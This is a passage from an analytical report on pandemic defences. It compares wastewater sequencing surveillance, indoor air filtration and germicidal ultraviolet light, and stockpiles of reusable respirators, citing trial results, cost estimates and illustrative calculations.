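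DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a similar contest in 2026. Rice University's *Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge* explains that teams first had to identify known pathogens in a complex sample, then find anomalies and trace their origin. DARPA says the best entries improved on current tools by orders of magnitude.

DARPA's contest used only computer data, which avoids handling dangerous organisms but doesn't show how well the tools would work on real sewage. Algorithms for detecting unknown threats are difficult to test because developers have no real examples to test them on. Developers can add invented sequences to real data and count how many the software finds, but the usefulness of this test depends on how closely the invented sequences resemble what an attacker would make.

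AI already helps with the more routine task of reviewing flagged reads. As the amount of data grew, SecureBio risked having more flagged reads than its reviewers could handle. It now gives the reads to leading AI models, along with a search tool and a set of criteria. SecureBio (2026) reports that this has cut the reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

### What the pilots have found

SecureBio's detection team, until recently the Nucleic Acid Observatory, belongs to a network of American laboratories called CASPER. The network sequences sewage from about 30 sites in ten states every week, usually to a depth of about a billion read pairs per sample.

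CASPER's most impressive result came from the Chicago area, where it detected measles in sewage from more than a million people. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* reports that only one person in the area, an unvaccinated child, was known to have the disease. One in a million is a thousand times lower than 0.1 percent, but a few reads were enough to identify measles because it is in the library. CASPER had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, but SecureBio points out that judging the network's performance also requires knowing how many cases it missed.

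Sequencing has also found viruses that most programmes would not have tested for. *Untargeted longitudinal ultra deep metagenomic sequencing of wastewater provides a comprehensive readout* (2025) describes weekly sampling at one site for a year and a half. According to a summary on the review site PREreview, the sequencing detected H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024, when the same strain was spreading among American dairy cattle, and an unexpected winter wave of influenza C. Both viruses were already known. None of these pilots has reported a new human pathogen, so the ability to find one is still inferred from how well the method finds familiar viruses.

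PCR networks are larger. Paulos, Zulli and colleagues (2026), in *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids*, tested 11,598 samples from 147 American treatment plants and found measles in 63. After a positive sample, the odds of a reported case nearby in the following week were about 16 times as high. Biobot Analytics' *Old virus, new data* describes a commercial network that found measles in 11 states in late 2025, including some with no reported cases. Scientific American's *The World Cup could be a petri dish for disease* (2026) describes how health scientists monitored sewage during the 2026 football World Cup for threats from measles to Ebola, with Biobot and SecureBio supplying data.

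Aircraft sewage may be a better place than city sewage to look for a disease that starts abroad. McLaren's team compared pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with city sewage from the same days in December 2023. The share of sequencing reads that came from human viruses was typically 13 times larger in the aircraft waste, probably because it had not passed through miles of bacteria-filled pipes. McLaren estimates that if 1 in 1,000 people had COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $1,000 with a city sample and $75 with an aircraft sample.

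The comparison covered only four days at one airport, and aircraft samples represent far fewer people than city samples. If 1 in 10,000 people were infected, a sample from 2,000 passengers would have only an 18 percent chance of including anyone infected, while a city of a million would have about 100 infected people. Sampling many airports would help. In simulations published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, St-Onge and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen airports around the world could give useful early warning of a respiratory disease.

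### How much warning?

If infections keep doubling at the same rate, the time left before everyone has been infected is:

time left = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share infected at detection) − laboratory delay

Once 0.1 percent of people have been infected, it takes about ten more doublings to reach everyone, or 30 days if infections double every three days. At 1 percent, between six and seven doublings are left, or about 20 days. Any delay between taking a sample and getting a result reduces the time left to respond. In Chicago, 19 days passed between taking the sample and finding measles in the data. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days.

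| Share infected when the laboratory takes the sample | Doublings left | Days left | After a 7-day delay | After a 19-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 40 | 33 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 30 | 23 | 11 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 20 | 13 | 1 |

These figures help compare investments, but they don't forecast when an epidemic would end, because real epidemics slow down before they reach everyone. For a fast disease, reducing the delay looks like a better investment than increasing sensitivity. Detecting a virus at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent gains 10 days but takes ten times as much sequencing, while cutting the delay from 19 days to 7 gains 12 days. SecureBio thinks it could reduce the delay to 5 days, and eventually to 3 with a large investment.

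Thirty days is too short to develop a new vaccine, so the warning is useful mainly because it lets governments hand out protective equipment and start slowing the epidemic earlier. If infections double every three days, starting ten days earlier means starting with about a tenth as many infections.

The percentages are for the city the laboratory monitors. The rest of the world has more time than the table shows if that city is among the first places affected, but people in a place without surveillance have less if the disease has already been spreading there for weeks.

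### Compared with clinics

Hospitals may detect a fast-moving disease with severe symptoms as soon as wastewater surveillance does. Suppose a sewage sample is taken when 1,000 people in a city of a million (0.1 percent) have been infected, up from 100 ten days earlier, and 5 percent of infected people need hospital care ten days after infection. Five patients will have reached hospital when the sample is taken, and about 25 when the result arrives a week later. The first public report of COVID-19, on 31 December 2019, described a similar number of patients, 27.

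The warning time from sewage testing can also vary widely between measles outbreaks. In Wisconsin, the laboratory found the first patient's virus in sewage on the same day that doctors reported the case. In Luna County, New Mexico, the first cases emerged 12 days after a positive sewage sample, according to CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026). Twelve days would be four doublings in the example above. Sewage testing can therefore sometimes be worthwhile even for a disease with obvious symptoms, especially in winter, when doctors might mistake it for influenza.

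Clinics might take years to notice a silent pathogen like the one in the "Stealth" scenario of Gopal and colleagues. If infections doubled every six months, detection at 0.1 percent would leave about five years to respond, and detection at 1 percent more than three. That would be enough time to develop a vaccine or treatment, and a laboratory delay of a few weeks would hardly matter. More sensitive sequencing would also be a much better investment, because each tenfold improvement would gain about 20 months, instead of the ten days it gains against a fast-spreading pathogen.

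This makes wastewater sequencing one of the few measures for which the threat of attack could matter more than its share of expected deaths suggests. The lowest estimate for natural pandemics is 400,000 deaths a year, and the corrected estimate for AI as a coach is 50,000. Suppose an early warning from sewage prevents 1 percent of deaths when a disease causes symptoms quickly and 10 percent when it spreads silently. If all natural pandemics cause symptoms quickly, surveillance prevents 4,000 natural deaths a year. If silent pathogens account for a tenth of the deaths in attacks, it prevents another 950. The AI threat then makes surveillance 24 percent more valuable, compared with 12.5 percent for a measure that works equally well in every case.

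These percentages are invented, and the extra advantage disappears if silent diseases are just as large a share of the natural threat. They may be, since HIV arose naturally and has killed more than 40 million people.

The cost is small enough that governments don't need to settle this question before funding a system. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a national system. If avoiding a death is worth $8.75 million, as Righetti estimates, the system would pay for itself by preventing 12 American deaths a year. If natural pandemics kill an average of 400,000 people a year and Americans die in proportion to their share of the world's population, 12 deaths is less than 0.1 percent of the expected American toll.

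### False alarms and missed warnings

A national system would produce many odd findings with innocent explanations. Lungfish (2026), a project that publishes wastewater data, found pig viruses in the sewage of Ottumwa, Iowa, which has a large pork plant. Near an international airport, CASPER found a mumps virus unlike the strains then circulating. It exactly matched a vaccine used outside the United States, so the source was probably a recently vaccinated traveller. Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some apparent HIV in their data came from laboratory material.

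When real attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms will produce far more false alarms than real ones. Thirty sites that each provide a weekly sample produce 1,560 samples a year. If one sample in a thousand raises a false alarm, there will be about 1.6 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1 percent a year, that is more than 150 false alarms for each real attack. Authorities would therefore need to confirm a finding by testing new sewage samples and then patients before they act, and this would use up some of the warning time.

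Sampling at treatment plants misses people who use septic tanks and the many people in poor countries who have no sewers, so it gives poor coverage of some of the places where a natural pandemic is most likely to start. Some pathogens also reach sewers only in tiny amounts. Grimm and colleagues found no influenza A in any of the samples analyzed without probes, although little influenza was circulating when most of them were taken. A virus that spreads silently might be equally hard to detect, which weakens the strongest argument for wastewater surveillance. SecureBio is therefore also testing other sources. It has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston, which should work better for respiratory viruses, and has studied monitoring donated blood.

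A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. Scientists testing stored sewage from Oregon found measles in a sample collected ten weeks before the first confirmed case in a 2024 outbreak, according to Particle News, but nobody had tested it at the time. In Hawaii, Biobot's measles finding led the health department to alert doctors and the public. A measles warning is easy to act on because doctors know the symptoms and have a vaccine. If sequencing revealed an unfamiliar virus that had not yet made anyone ill, officials would have to decide whether to disrupt people's lives because of a few dozen reads.

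## What would cleaner indoor air achieve?

An air filter or germicidal lamp that runs every day is already working before anyone notices an outbreak or develops a vaccine. In laboratories, these devices remove or inactivate viruses very quickly, but trials in real buildings have mostly found little or no effect on infections.

### How a shared room spreads disease

People release tiny wet particles when they breathe, talk and cough. Large particles soon fall, but small ones can float for hours and spread through a room. A pupil can therefore infect someone on the far side of a classroom. There are three main ways to reduce the amount of live virus in the air:

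- Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, through windows or with fans.
- Filtration pulls air through a material that traps particles. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometres wide, the hardest size to catch.
- Ultraviolet light damages a virus's genetic material, so the virus stays in the air but can no longer infect anyone.

Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which harms skin and eyes. Installers therefore aim the light above people's heads and rely on moving air to carry particles through it. Far-UVC light barely penetrates skin, so far-UVC lamps can shine throughout the room.

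Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, define *N* equivalent changes as the reduction in live pathogens that a room would get from *N* times its own volume of pathogen-free air each hour. If the clean air mixes fully with the air already in the room, one change removes about 63 percent of the particles and three remove 95 percent. Changes from different methods add up, so two from ventilation and six from filters make eight.

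### A classroom at two and at eight changes

The Wells-Riley equation estimates each person's risk of infection in a shared room:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*I* × *q* × *p* × *t* ÷ *Q*)

Here, *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the number of quanta each releases per hour, *p* the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* the time in hours, and *Q* the volume of clean air supplied per hour. A quantum is the dose that would infect 63 percent of the people who inhaled it.

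Suppose, with purely illustrative inputs, that a classroom holds 200 cubic metres of air, one infectious pupil releases 20 quanta an hour, and everyone breathes half a cubic metre an hour for six hours. At two air changes an hour, *Q* is 400 cubic metres an hour. Each classmate inhales 20 × 0.5 × 6 ÷ 400 = 0.15 quanta and has a 14 percent risk of infection. At eight air changes an hour, the dose is a quarter as large and the risk is 3.7 percent. The table adds a disease ten times as contagious.

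| Quanta released per hour | Risk at two changes | Risk at eight changes | Infections among 25 classmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3.7% | Falls from 3.5 to 0.9 |
| 200 | 78% | 31% | Falls from 19 to 8 |

For the more contagious disease, the room would need about 74 changes an hour to bring the expected number of infections down to one.

The equation assumes that air mixes evenly, so it leaves out the extra risk of sitting next to the infectious pupil. It also covers only one room. If half of all transmission happens through shared air in public buildings, and cleaner air prevents three-quarters of that half, total transmission falls by about 37 percent. In the earlier example, the epidemic's doubling time would lengthen from three days to five. Even perfectly clean air in those buildings would prevent only half of transmission, too little to stop that epidemic.

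### What each method can supply

Raising the classroom from two changes to eight takes 1,200 cubic metres of clean air an hour, about as much as three typical portable HEPA cleaners provide. Lerner and colleagues collected these results for the main methods:

| Method | Equivalent changes per hour | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Open windows and doors | Median of 28 in eight hospitals | Weather, noise and outdoor pollution |
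| Better filters in existing ducts | 1.4 extra in a simulated office | Many fans are too weak for dense filters |
| One portable HEPA cleaner | 10 in a room of 50 cubic metres | Noise, which leads people to turn it down |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 10 to 50 or more in test chambers | Needs ceilings above 2.4 metres |
| Far-UVC | 35 to 184 in a test chamber | Cost and uncertain long-term safety |

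The figures for far-UVC come from tests with a bacterium, and the higher one required much brighter light.

### Do cleaner rooms mean fewer infections?

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a tuberculosis outbreak at a university. Lerner and colleagues cite a study in which infections among close contacts fell by 97 percent after better ventilation gave classrooms 14 to 15 air changes an hour. Upper-room ultraviolet light also seemed to prevent measles in early American school trials, but later trials did not reproduce this result. Researchers have since blamed the failures on infections that pupils caught elsewhere, such as on school buses.

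A large recent trial of filters found no clear benefit. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 95 English care homes to use HEPA filters for a winter or carry on as usual, and 91 of them completed the trial. Residents had an average of 0.99 respiratory infections with the filters and 1.04 without them. After adjustment, the rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the 95 percent interval ran from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher. That excludes the 50 percent reduction the trial was designed to detect, but not a reduction of 25 percent, which would still be useful.

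The filters were usually switched on, but they did not clean much air. In bedrooms they ran on the quietest setting and supplied 60 cubic metres an hour, or two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-metre room. The setting for communal rooms supplied 160 cubic metres an hour, which would add less than one air change an hour in the example classroom. Hay and colleagues doubt that homes would have accepted more filters or noisier ones. Residents may also have caught most infections at close range or by touch. Nobody measured the air, so it isn't possible to tell from the trial which explanation is right.

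The evidence from schools is mixed. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a scoping review, cites a randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms in which purifiers reduced air pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent. Asthma or irritation, rather than infection, may have caused some of those absences. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* reports another randomised trial, in which HEPA purifiers reduced the diversity of viruses in the air by about a third but did not reduce pupils' overall exposure to respiratory viruses. *Evaluating air cleaner effectiveness in schools* (Janssen, Linde and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial covering 180 classrooms.

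*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet light in the communal areas of four Australian care homes. Each home had two matched zones, which took turns to have the lamps on. Residents had 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off, a 9 percent lower rate that could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which the researchers added after extending the trial, found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent. Both results are consistent with a small benefit, but the first deserves more weight because the researchers planned that analysis in advance.

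A Danish study of far-UVC reported a much larger effect, but its design was weak. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had lamps only in common rooms and one that also had them in bedrooms. The rate of infections treated in hospital was 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms and 31 percent lower in the home with more lamps, though the interval for the second figure ran from a large benefit to a doubling of infections.

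Nobody assigned the homes at random, and a single home can differ from others for many reasons. More light was also associated with a smaller effect, the opposite of what one would expect if the lamps were responsible. The total included urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria. One of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

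Such a trial is under way in Canada, and Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. A French trial of conventional ultraviolet light has put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices have hidden filters that block the light, so neither staff nor residents know which are working. Under the trial's protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, the second and last winter was due to end in April 2026.

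The classroom example helps explain why impressive laboratory results may not prevent many more infections. Increasing air changes from two to eight lowers each pupil's risk by about 10 percentage points, but increasing them from eight to 184 lowers it by only 3.5 more, because little risk is left in the shared air. Pupils can still infect each other at lunch or at home. Very high rates matter mainly for extremely contagious diseases.

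### Is far-UVC safe?

Short-term studies have found no acute harm to skin or eyes from properly filtered far-UVC lamps. The evidence on long-term exposure is thinner. In one study, hairless mice received up to 400 millijoules per square centimetre a day for 66 weeks without developing the DNA damage that usually precedes skin cancer. In another, mice about 10,000 times as prone to ultraviolet-induced skin cancer as normal ones developed no tumours in 15 weeks. The only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year, who were exposed for less than seven hours a week on average.

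A few results are less reassuring. One laboratory study found signs of DNA damage in human retinal cells, and another found minor skin damage in mice at a low dose. Official exposure limits also differ widely. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection recommends at most 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists allows 160 for eyes and 480 for skin.

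Far-UVC also turns some oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with scented cleaning products to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour. It reports that one lamp, the number the manufacturer recommends for a room of that size, made no significant difference, though the averages suggest a small rise in ozone of nearly 3 parts per billion relative to the lounge next door. Four lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion, but at an average brightness about five times the stricter exposure limit. More ventilation would lower these levels, and carbon filters can remove ozone.

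For rooms where people spend many hours, Lerner and colleagues currently recommend upper-room ultraviolet with a few air cleaners, or air cleaners alone if the ceiling is low. They would use far-UVC first in places that people visit briefly. According to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), no company can afford to produce the safety evidence that cautious institutions expect, so better evidence may need public or charitable money.

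### Emergency options

Most buildings will not have been upgraded when the next pandemic begins, but people can improvise an air cleaner by taping a household fan to one or more furnace filters. The Corsi-Rosenthal box, which uses four or five filters, costs less than $100, and in some laboratory tests it cleaned 1,000 to 1,400 cubic metres of air an hour. A single box could therefore raise the example classroom from two air changes an hour to the equivalent of between seven and nine. The boxes are bulky and noisy, and people have to build them properly. There is good evidence that they remove particles, but much less that they reduce infections. Shops could also run out of fans and filters if everyone wanted them at once.

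Glycol vapour is a less familiar option. Triethylene glycol, a liquid that theatres use to make fog, evaporates into the air and collects in the droplets that carry viruses, where it seems to damage the viruses' outer membranes and proteins. In chamber tests reported in *Inactivation of airborne pathogen surrogates by triethylene glycol* (Desai, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), the vapour inactivated at least 99 percent of every airborne microbe tested except a mould after 35 minutes. The two viruses in the tests infect bacteria, not people, and several of the researchers have ties to the manufacturer.

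Little of the evidence on glycol vapour comes from occupied buildings. Some hospital studies in the 1940s found that it reduced microbes in the air, but its effect on infections was unclear. Siddiqui and Pannu (2026), in *Glycol vapor pathogen disinfection*, report that humidity and temperature change how well the vapour works, and that ventilation and efficient filters make it less effective. The vapour may therefore add less than expected in a building that is already well ventilated or filtered.

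Siddiqui and Pannu expect disinfection to need much less glycol than theatrical fog, but their figures don't clearly support this. Theatre workers breathed an average of about 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre, and some had irritated throats or reduced lung function. American government tests of disinfection used 1.2 to 1.5 milligrams. Both are well below the workplace limit of 10, but staying under that limit doesn't guarantee that children or people with asthma could safely breathe the vapour every day. During a very lethal pandemic, a few months of throat irritation might be acceptable if the vapour protected people, and testing it in real buildings beforehand would show whether it does.

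### Costs and everyday benefits

Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,300 over five years, including electricity and replacement parts. A typical home in their trial had 35 residents, who would have about 36 respiratory infections between them each winter. If the filters really prevented 8 percent of these, the home would avoid about three infections a year for roughly £700 each. That is expensive if the infection is a cold, but not if it would have put someone in hospital. If the filters prevented a third of infections, each would cost about £170 to prevent.

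Air cleaners look more cost-effective in a classroom. Suppose 25 pupils each miss five days a year through illness, and an air cleaner that costs $200 a year reduces absences by 11 percent, as in the Italian trial. The class would gain about 14 school days a year, at a cost of about $15 each. A parent who misses a day's work to care for a sick child usually loses far more than $15.

Ultraviolet systems vary widely in price. An upper-room fixture costs $900 to $1,600, and one study found that each air change cost nearly ten times less with these fixtures than with ventilation or portable cleaners. Lerner and colleagues cite an estimate of $10,000 to $20,000 a year for far-UVC in a space of 1,000 square feet (93 square metres). At that rate, far-UVC for the example classroom would cost at least $7,000 a year, and it would have to become much cheaper before most schools could use it.

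These everyday benefits arrive whether or not there is a pandemic, which makes cleaner air a safer investment than a stockpile that may never be used. They also make AI matter less to the decision. Suppose an upgrade costs $100 and returns $60 through fewer seasonal infections and $30 through protection from natural pandemics. If AI-enabled attacks add 12.5 percent to expected pandemic deaths, and the upgrade works equally well against them, its total return rises from $90 to just under $94. Slightly better evidence on seasonal infections could easily change the estimated return by more than this increase.

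### Against an engineered pathogen

Filters and lamps work on any airborne pathogen and can run all the time, so widespread far-UVC could end an outbreak without anyone noticing it, according to *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a draft essay. This is possible for a disease that spreads slowly. If cleaner air prevented 37 percent of transmission, an *R* of 1.5 would fall to 0.94, and the outbreak would die out.

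Lerner and colleagues expect engineered pathogens to be more contagious than natural ones, so they want methods more powerful than ordinary ventilation. They cite a simulation of measles in schools that combined HEPA filters, extra ventilation and large portable air cleaners. Even with all three measures, unvaccinated pupils had 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms. Against a disease as contagious as measles, cleaner air would mainly slow the spread until a vaccine was available.

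Upgrades to public buildings would also leave people exposed at home, where families spend many hours close together. A portable cleaner in a sick person's bedroom could help, but it wouldn't protect someone leaning over the bed. Air cleaners also don't stop diseases that spread through food, water, sex or insect bites.

The priorities change if the pathogen survives in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, because opening a window, one of the best ways to protect the classroom, would let the pathogen in. If outdoor air leaks into a house at half an air change per hour and indoor filters provide the equivalent of eight, the indoor concentration would settle at 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 6 percent of the outdoor level. Reducing it to a thousandth of the outdoor level would take filtration equivalent to about 500 air changes per hour.

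Filtering the air on its way in would work much better. A fan can push outdoor air through a HEPA filter into a sealed building and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out instead of in. Hospitals protect patients with very weak immune systems this way. Few homes have such a system, and residents could still bring in contaminated dust on their shoes and clothes.

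## What would stockpiled protective equipment achieve?

A mask protects its wearer anywhere, including at a patient's bedside, while cleaner air protects people only in the rooms that have it. Stockpiles also hold gowns and gloves, which matter most for diseases such as Ebola that spread through body fluids. The debate about engineered pathogens is mostly about masks because airborne diseases are the hardest to avoid.

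### Four kinds of mask

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. Someone wearing a mask with a factor of 10 breathes in a tenth of the particles they would without it.

The four main types are:

- surgical masks, which are loose and leak at the sides
- N95s, which are disposable, fit tightly and filter out at least 95 percent of test particles
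- elastomeric respirators, usually half-masks that cover the nose and mouth
- powered air-purifying respirators (PAPRs), in which a battery-driven fan blows filtered air into a hood or mask.

The table's first column gives Snyder-Beattie's estimates for his four-pillars plan. The second gives the protection that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, assumes equipment provides when an employer trains staff and checks its fit.

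| | Estimated protection factor | OSHA's assumption | Price | Reuse | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | None | 5 to 10 cents | Single use | A few years |
| N95 | 10 to 100 | 10 | $0.50 to $1 | About five uses | About 5 years |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | 10 | $20 to $80 | Thousands of shifts | 10 years, but 5 for filters |
| PAPR | About 10,000 | 25 to 1,000 | $600 to $2,500 | Years | Limited by batteries |

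The shelf lives for N95s and elastomerics come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. Snyder-Beattie is more optimistic and has suggested that an elastomeric could last 20 years in storage.

The two columns of protection factors differ so much mainly because of fit. Air takes the easiest path, so a small gap at the edge of a mask can let in more particles than the filter does:

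protection factor ≈ 1 ÷ (share of air that leaks in + share of particles that pass the filter)

A very good filter lets through 0.03 percent of particles. If 1 percent of the air leaks in around it, the protection factor is about 97. If 10 percent leaks in, the factor falls to 10, and a better filter would hardly help. A half-mask must reach a factor of at least 100 to pass an American fit test, which lasts a few minutes. OSHA assumes a factor of only 10 in daily work because masks slip, and a beard can break the seal completely.

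Elastomeric respirators generally seal better than N95s. Walker, Straus and colleagues (2024) report in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* that a presenter at a 2024 meeting attributed their advantage over N95s to smaller leaks, not better filters. But many people outside hospitals have nobody to help them find a mask that fits.

### Why 100 times 100 makes 10,000

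Masks protect far better when both people wear them. Suppose an infected worker breathes out 10,000 particles that would reach a colleague if neither wore a mask. If both wear masks that cut particles 100-fold in either direction, 100 particles escape the worker's mask and one gets through the colleague's. Snyder-Beattie thinks a 10,000-fold reduction might stop transmission between people of even the most contagious pathogen physically possible.

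This works only if the mask filters the air its wearer breathes out. Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases exhaled air unfiltered, which makes breathing easier but leaves the colleague with a protection factor of little more than 100. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the newest models filter in both directions, so a government would have to specify two-way filtration when buying them.

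The two factors also multiply only if both people wear a mask, as in a power station where everyone has one. A cashier serving unmasked customers gets only the benefit of the cashier's own mask. The same is true of anyone exposed to a pathogen that blows in from soil or dust, as mirror bacteria might, because nobody can mask the source.

### What people achieve in practice

People have to take masks off to eat and drink. If someone wears a mask for a share *w* of the time they are exposed, then:

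achieved protection = 1 ÷ (1 − *w* + *w* ÷ protection factor)

A mask with a protection factor of 100, worn 90 percent of the time, gives an overall protection factor of about 9. Raising the mask's factor to 10,000 would increase the overall factor only to about 10. A workplace with excellent masks therefore also needs somewhere safe for people to take them off and eat, perhaps outdoors or in a room with well-filtered air.

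In the largest trial of masks among the public, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues randomly chose half of 600 Bangladeshi villages to receive free masks and encouragement to wear them during COVID-19 (*Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, 2022). Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent. Symptomatic infections were about 9 percent less common than in the other villages, and about 11 percent less common in villages that received surgical masks, but both margins of error extended to no effect.

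*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022) raised a further doubt, because the two groups had almost the same number of these infections, 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others. The rate was lower in the mask villages mainly because staff, who knew which villages were which, had enrolled more people there. If that difference in enrolment biased the result, the benefit could be much smaller than 9 percent. Even without this problem, the trial measured a programme that left more than half of people unmasked, so it provides little evidence of how well a mask protects someone who always wears it.

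Trials in health workers have mostly failed to show that N95s work better than surgical masks:

- Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues (2019), in *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel*, followed American clinic staff over several winters. Staff caught influenza in 8.2 percent of the seasons they spent in the N95 group and 7.2 percent of those in the surgical-mask group.
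- Loeb, Bartholomew and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers*, studied about 1,000 people in four countries. About 9 percent of the N95 group and 10 percent of the surgical-mask group caught COVID-19. The interval ran from 23 percent fewer infections with surgical masks to 69 percent more.
- MacIntyre, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Three Options for N95 Respirators and Medical Masks in Health Workers*, found more of a difference in Beijing hospitals. Respiratory illness affected 7 percent of staff told to wear N95s throughout their shifts and 17 percent of those with surgical masks. There was no clear difference in infections that a laboratory had confirmed as viral.

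The better filter may protect people more than these results suggest, because participants could catch the same viruses at home or in a canteen, where they wore no mask. In the Beijing trial, only 57 percent of those told to wear an N95 all day wore it for most of their working time. None of the three trials included elastomeric respirators, so the case for those relies on particle measurements rather than infections prevented.

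Discomfort is one reason people take masks off. *Innovating Respirators* (Montazeri and Sandbrink, 2022) lists skin reactions and headaches among the problems during COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie conceded to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that elastomeric respirators collect condensation, make it harder to talk and look a bit scary. People seem to tolerate more discomfort when the danger is greater. Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers in which respondents preferred elastomerics to N95s in high-risk situations.

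### Thirty million respirators for $500 million

Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that 12 million to 45 million Americans would have to keep going to work in a catastrophe while everyone else stayed at home. He proposes stockpiling 30 million elastomeric respirators for these workers, at a cost of less than $500 million.

That budget allows $16.67 per respirator, which is below his own price range. The table shows what 30 million respirators would cost at different prices.

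| Price each | Where the price comes from | Cost of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | What some overseas manufacturers say they can nearly match or beat | $150 million |
| $10 | Snyder-Beattie's target | $300 million |
| $20 to $40 | Federation of American Scientists | $600 million to $1.2 billion |
| $50 | Walker and colleagues' proposal to buy 200,000 for about $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| $80 | Top of Snyder-Beattie's range | $2.4 billion |

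The plan therefore assumes a large discount. A single order for 30 million might well secure one, since the market is now small and the product is mostly moulded rubber or silicone. But the newest models, which filter exhaled air, are unlikely to be the cheapest.

Some workers cannot wear a tight mask. For them, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific recommends that a tenth of a stockpile be powered air-purifying respirators (PAPRs), according to Walker and colleagues. A stockpile of 30 million would then include 3 million PAPRs, which at $600 each would cost $1.8 billion, more than three times the whole budget. Ordering loose hoods with cheaper fans might reduce this cost. Leaving out PAPRs altogether would save the money but leave these workers unprotected.

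The number of workers who would need protection is also uncertain. Gryphon Scientific's figure is 58 million elastomeric respirators, enough for 150 days with some allowance for loss and damage. *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, by Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues, counts 85 million essential workers outside health care. That count follows the government's list from COVID-19 and includes 10 million people in education and half a million religious workers. Most of these people could stay at home for a few months without disrupting basic services such as water. The lower estimates are more reasonable for an emergency that threatens those services, though a government would have to decide beforehand which workers to include.

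Elastomerics are still cheaper than N95s in a long emergency. Fechter-Leggett and colleagues estimate that 85 million workers would need between 1.3 billion N95s (one a week for 15 weeks) and 17 billion (one a day for 40 weeks). At $1 each, 17 billion N95s would cost $17 billion, while 85 million elastomerics at $20 to $40 each would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. In the 15-week emergency, the N95s would cost less than the elastomerics, at about $1.3 billion.

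The saving is even larger in hospitals, where staff may use a new N95 for each patient. A model described in the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimated that a severe pandemic would require more than 6 million disposable respirators per million people, compared with slightly more than 10,000 if hospitals used elastomerics instead. The model leaves out the cost of cleaning the elastomerics.

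### What happened to earlier stockpiles

The American national stockpile gave out tens of millions of N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government did not replace most of them. In April 2020 the stockpile was sending out the last of its protective equipment (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). The health department's inspector general concluded that staff had distributed supplies competently but had too little to distribute (OIG, 2023, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*). By September 2020 the federal government had supplied 92.4 million N95s, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. That is fewer than two for each of the country's roughly 50 million essential workers.

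Buying more during the emergency was hard because every country wanted the same products. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that factories can take months to increase production of disposable masks, and that most of the respirators in the American stockpile are foreign-made disposables.

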